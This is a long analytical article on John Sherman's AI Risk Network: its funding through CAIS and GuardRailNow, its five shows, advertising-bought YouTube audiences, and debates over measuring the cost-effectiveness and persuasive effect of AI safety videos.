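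A message about unfairness isn't necessarily calmer either. It has to blame someone for the unfairness, and Transformer describes an online public ready to cheer attacks on chief executives for reasons that had little to do with extinction. The Indiana shooting also suggests this. Trippenbach's approach may reach more people than Sherman's, but there is no strong reason to think it would make the angriest of them less dangerous.

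Dividing the public into audiences is also difficult because remarks meant for one audience can reach another. This had already happened to Sherman. He made his remarks about the laboratories to people who had chosen to listen to a long podcast about extinction, but somebody then cut them into a compilation that reached a wider audience.

CAIS later advertised for a Head of Public Engagement in *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, and on 8 June 2026 it named Rochelle Nadhiri, a former head of communications at the trading app Robinhood who had also worked at Meta (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Nadhiri will run media relations and "narrative strategy", and turn AI safety research into stories for policymakers, journalists, the technology industry and the general public, whereas Sherman's job had been to reach everyday people. Both appointees began with a similar point. Sherman had said that extinction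 was "not academic or remote" and finished with the slaughtered family, while Nadhiri said that AI safety was "no longer an abstract issue" and finished with "real institutions, real policy decisions, and real lives". The 2026 announcement does not mention extinction.

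## The AI Risk Network and the evidence on its audience

By mid-July 2025, weeks after losing his post at CAIS, Sherman was turning his podcast into a network of shows. He funded it first through a small fundraising body he ran with a friend, and then through a charity with staff.

### Dads Against AGI and GuardRailNow

Earlier that year, Sherman and Louis Berman had started raising money as Dads Against AGI Inc. Berman is a technologist and currency trader who lives outside Philadelphia, has written two books on existential risk and lobbies Congress as a PauseAI volunteer. Their appeal on Manifund presented *For Humanity* as the first of many media projects. In the twelve months before the appeal, they had raised about $30,000, mostly from listeners and YouTube subscribers. Berman's Manifund profile shows a $20,000 gift to Dads Against AGI, which came through the appeal and so was probably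 on top of the $30,000.

The next organization was GuardRailNow, which names Sherman as its founder in one fundraising profile and says there that it funds The AI Risk Network. In another profile, it gives a Baltimore location and a federal tax number, and describes itself as a 501(c)(3), the usual legal form for an American charity. The AI Risk Network seems to be the name of the shows rather than a third organization, since its entry in a directory of nonprofits gives GuardRailNow's web address.

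GuardRailNow may be Dads Against AGI under another name, but the public evidence is mixed. Sherman founded both, and Berman gave to both. GuardRailNow lists $25,000 from Berman, which could include the earlier $20,000. But it lists only $13,824 from all its other private donors to date, less than half of what Dads Against AGI said it had raised in a single year. The simplest explanation would be that the two keep separate accounts. Neither organization mentions the other in its appeals, and only a tax filing or a company record could settle whether they are legally the same organization.

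The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was the largest donor to Sherman's next venture, the charity GuardRailNow. GuardRailNow's *Amplifying AI Extinction Risk Awareness Before It's Too Late* reports $198,728 in total funding, about four fifths of it ($160,000) from CAIS, but doesn't date the payment. Sherman was already announcing a newly funded nonprofit on 5 June 2025, so CAIS probably agreed to the money at about the time it dismissed him, after his remarks about the laboratories.

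The $198,728 would have covered about four months, based on a comment by Lindsay Langenhoven, a writer on the staff, that the network cost about $50,000 a month to run. A public fundraiser, GuardRailNow's *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, had a goal of $300,000 but had raised $250, from one supporter, by June 2026. The network also had some other income. Sherman advertised a news service on the show in September 2025, and by May 2026 he was offering longer write-ups to paying subscribers. The network was still releasing episodes in September 2026, so it must have found more money or cut its costs.

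### Five shows on one channel

| Show | Hosts | Subject and intended audience |
|---|---|---|
| *For Humanity* | John Sherman | Interviews about AI risk for the general public |
| *Warning Shots* | Sherman, Liron Shapira and Michael of the channel Lethal Intelligence | The week's AI news, in about half an hour |
| *Unsafe Mode* | Parents | What AI means for families, for mothers and fathers |
| *Last Laugh* | Sherman, with comedians | Comedy for people who would rather not think about the danger |
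| *Am I?* | Researchers | Whether AI systems might be conscious |

*Warning Shots* has kept up its weekly schedule. According to The AI Risk Network's listing for the show, episode 33 came out on 15 March 2026, and by late September the show had passed episode 58.

The AI Risk Network had a more unusual plan for *Unsafe Mode*. In *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, it advertised for an unpaid volunteer, a parent "gravely concerned about AI extinction risk" who could speak calmly on the air but needed no expertise. Every other week the hosts would spend about an hour on a subject such as deepfakes, social media or the future of school. The conversation would be about everyday family worries, but the person leading it would already believe that AI might kill everyone. This plan is close to the "on-ramp" that Fournes later recommended to Sherman.

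In the same advertisement, the network promised the new host "more than 200k" YouTube subscribers from the first episode. It could promise this because it was about to rename the *For Humanity* channel and put every show on it. The subscriber count is therefore a poor guide to any one show's audience. On 16 July 2025, someone who had subscribed in 2024 for interviews about extinction also became a subscriber to a comedy show and a parenting show. Neither appeal gives separate figures for the shows.

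### How far *For Humanity* has widened

Since September 2025 Sherman has widened the podcast's range of subjects, mostly by covering data centres. At least four episodes between May and September 2026 were mainly about them. AI companions took up the "AI husband" episode and part of another with three young activists. *Am I?* covers consciousness instead, and no *For Humanity* episode in The AI Risk Network's list since September 2025 has been mainly about it.

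One of the four, Jon Billow, gave listeners a reason to think they had more time than Sherman says. Billow's firm makes and installs electrical equipment for data centres and navy ships, and he told Sherman that about five manufacturers supply the critical power equipment, all with long backlogs. According to The AI Risk Network's notes, Billow thought this put the laboratories' plans five to seven years behind schedule and that governments should use the delay to prepare. His forecast is about data-centre construction, and better software could make up some of the lost time. Still, it conflicts with the two-to-five-year timeline Sherman had given a month earlier.

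In late August Sherman interviewed a retired emergency manager from Round Rock, Texas, identified in the notes only as Gary. After a data centre near his house caught fire, Gary got the fire report through a public records request. Forty-four firefighters had taken almost five hours to control the fire, and smoke had drifted into the houses next door. Gary thinks fire is a good argument because developers have prepared answers about noise and water but not yet about burning batteries. A week later, a farmers' leader made the same point about rural fire departments.

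None of this has much to do with the risk of extinction from AI, but Sherman has a use for it. Gary thought the opponents of data centres, who come from both parties, might be the easiest people to persuade about extinction risk. In May, Sherman had asked Schlossberg how people at one of her meetings would respond to ten minutes on extinction, and she was encouraging. Gary and Schlossberg know their audiences well, but they were guessing, and neither had tried it.

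The newest episode in The AI Risk Network's feed in early October 2026, dated 25 September, returned to the original subject. Yampolskiy, on his third visit, proposed that the world keep building "tools", narrow systems whose makers can check what they do, and ban "agents", general systems smarter than people. Sherman, who agrees with Yampolskiy about nearly everything, objected that narrow tools may become general as they improve. Yampolskiy admitted this but thought engineers would notice if, for example, a self-driving car started to play chess and talk philosophy, and could then go back to the previous version. That works only if the car shows its new abilities while somebody can still switch it off.

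### Buying an audience

The 2025 appeal openly describes how Sherman found his subscribers through advertising. He wanted the money only for Google and YouTube advertisements, which promoted both full episodes and short videos. He used people's interests and viewing habits to target parents, workers, young adults and older Americans. Many of the short videos were mainly about subjects other than AI. One might begin with a life tip, a meme or a surprising fact and end with a brief warning about AGI. Sherman called this "stealth-style messaging" and said it reached people who would never look up AI risk.

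He wrote that some of these videos turned 20 to 30 percent of their viewers into subscribers, which would be a very high rate. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, reported in a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) that his most-watched TikTok clip had 1.4 million views and brought him about 11,000 followers, fewer than one for every hundred views. The comparison is imperfect because TikTok and YouTube differ, and an advertiser can target people who are likely to subscribe. But Sherman said only "some" of the videos did so well and gave no view counts, so the figure may come from a few videos with very few views. Even if the figure is right, subscribing after watching a life tip doesn't show that someone wants an hour-long podcast about human extinction.

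The total did rise quickly. The appeal contains two counts, "over 100,000" in the summary and "more than 50,000" in Sherman's biography. He described the higher one as a recent milestone, so the biography was probably out of date. His target in the appeal was more than a million within six to nine months. The Center for AI Safety put the total at over 150,000 in May 2025. The most recent count in any of the network's appeals and notices is the "more than 200k" promised to the *Unsafe Mode* host before the July relaunch, which is now well over a year old.

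After the relaunch, a commenter on GuardRailNow's appeal noticed that the videos had "tons of views" but very few likes, about a twentieth of what other channels had for the same number of views. "It feels like the views are bought," the commenter wrote, and asked for an explanation. Langenhoven replied that likes are optional and that the network had "recently prioritized reach". She did not deny buying views, and had earlier told another commenter that donations would go partly to advertising. Paying YouTube to show people a video is legitimate, unlike paying for fake viewers, but a view gained this way may come from somebody who never chose to watch.

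### What a dollar buys

Marcus Abramovitch, who recommends grants for Manifund, and Austin Chen, who works there, were trying to put a price on this kind of attention when Trazzi posted his figures. They took their model from GiveWell, an evaluator that publishes its calculations of how much good health charities do per dollar. In September 2025 Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a unit for videos, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. One viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person. The formula is:

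Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population counts as 1, and someone with more influence counts for more. Qf is how well the video gets an important message across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who makes AI safety explainers. Qm, between −1 and 1, is how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants viewers to hear. Abramovitch then divided the result by the cost of the videos, including the makers' unpaid time and allowing for any income from advertisements and sponsors. He collected view counts and video lengths with a script. He used creators' own viewing data where they sent it, and otherwise assumed that people watched 33 percent of a video.

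That assumption greatly affects the estimates for podcasts. If an hour-long episode gets 50,000 views and the average viewer watches 33 percent of it, the total is 990,000 viewer-minutes. Trazzi reported that viewers of his own most popular podcasts watched 12 percent on average, which would reduce the total to 360,000.

Michael Dickens, another commenter, left out the quality scores and ranked ten channels by views per dollar. The AI Risk Network came sixth, with 8 views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, and AI in Context, a channel from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was second with 36. Dickens also published a score that combines views with viewer-minutes. The network's viewer-minutes per dollar, calculated backwards from that score, are almost exactly the average for the ten channels, which would put it fifth. Its long episodes raise this figure, provided that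 people watch them.

Chen had more confidence in the ranking than in the value of a single unit, but correcting the figures can easily change the ranking too. Trazzi pointed out that Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with all 17 million views on the institute's channel, when the podcast itself had about one million. Correcting that would drop the podcast below Sherman's network. Miles wrote that he had received about $300,000, not the $1 million Abramovitch had assumed. Using the lower figure would move Miles above Sherman's network, although the $1 million was partly meant to cover unpaid work.

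The quality scores are even less reliable. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube interviews a combined score of 0.2, while Trazzi gave them 2.7, more than thirteen times as high. Abramovitch also valued viewers who might go into technical AI safety work, and thought a poor computer science student at MIT more worth reaching than an average property developer in Miami. Sherman wants to reach people like the property developer, so a low audience score would partly mean that he had reached his intended audience.

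### Paid views

Trazzi also complained that some podcasts on the list had inflated their views with advertising. He did not name them in public, but he compared likes with views, as the commenter had done for the network. By this test, a video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has 20 to 40 times fewer likes than expected without promotion. He argued that if nearly all of a channel's views come from advertisements, its score measures little besides the price of advertising on YouTube.

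Abramovitch replied that the calculation already included the cost of advertising, and that there is nothing wrong with a viewer seeing a video they would otherwise have missed. Chen agreed, and wondered whether more creators should buy advertisements. The reply is fair on cost but doesn't address watch time. By Abramovitch's own rough estimate, a promoted view costs three cents and lasts about 15 seconds. Where he had no viewing data from the creator, his method would count the same view of an hour-long episode as about 20 minutes, or 80 times as much. At three cents a view, the $30,000 that Dads Against AGI had raised in a year would buy a million views and perhaps 250,000 minutes of watch time. Buying views is a sensible way to introduce people to an idea, but the view count is then a poor measure of how many of them stayed to hear it.

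### Evidence of persuasion

Trazzi argued in a follow-up article, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. His example was a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, devoted entirely to urging viewers to email their representatives using a ControlAI tool. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with a much larger channel, Rational Animations, on a video that drew 1.4 million views, but people at both organisations told Trazzi that it produced far fewer emails.

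Trazzi was not neutral, since he had done badly in the original ranking. Emails are an imperfect measure too, because one that takes 17 seconds to send may come from somebody who was already convinced. Trazzi also conceded that a video might be the first step in a career change that takes years. Still, the comparison between the two videos is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger audience means a bigger effect.

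The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works mainly through newspapers and magazines, has tried to measure changes of mind directly by asking people whether AI is an existential risk before and after they saw one of its articles or videos. Its founder reported in the discussion of Abramovitch's article that an average of 22 percent changed their answer and kept the new one. From this he estimated that the group had persuaded about 1.8 million people. That estimate is much less reliable than the survey result, because people in a survey know that someone wants their opinion and probably read more carefully than newspaper readers do. The founder also admitted that his readership estimates, mostly taken from circulation figures, may be too high.

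Even so, that is a better kind of evidence than any available for Sherman. Nobody has published a survey of his viewers' opinions before and after they watched, or a count of how many wrote to Congress or joined a group because of him. The subscriber total is not a substitute for either, especially since some subscribers came through advertising.

Other campaigners have tried to reach existing audiences. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that AI safety groups, including ControlAI, were trying to recruit established creators, mostly science educators and people who made videos about AI. They had approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, about a hundred times the network's last count. Veritasium's viewers chose the channel and presumably trust it, and Sherman cannot rely on either for his short videos that end with a warning.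 However, few science educators are likely to talk about slaughtered families, and creators decide for themselves what to say.

Sherman could get better evidence without a bigger audience. When he sent listeners to the CAIS petition, he used the same web address CAIS gave everyone. With his own address, he could have counted how many of them signed.
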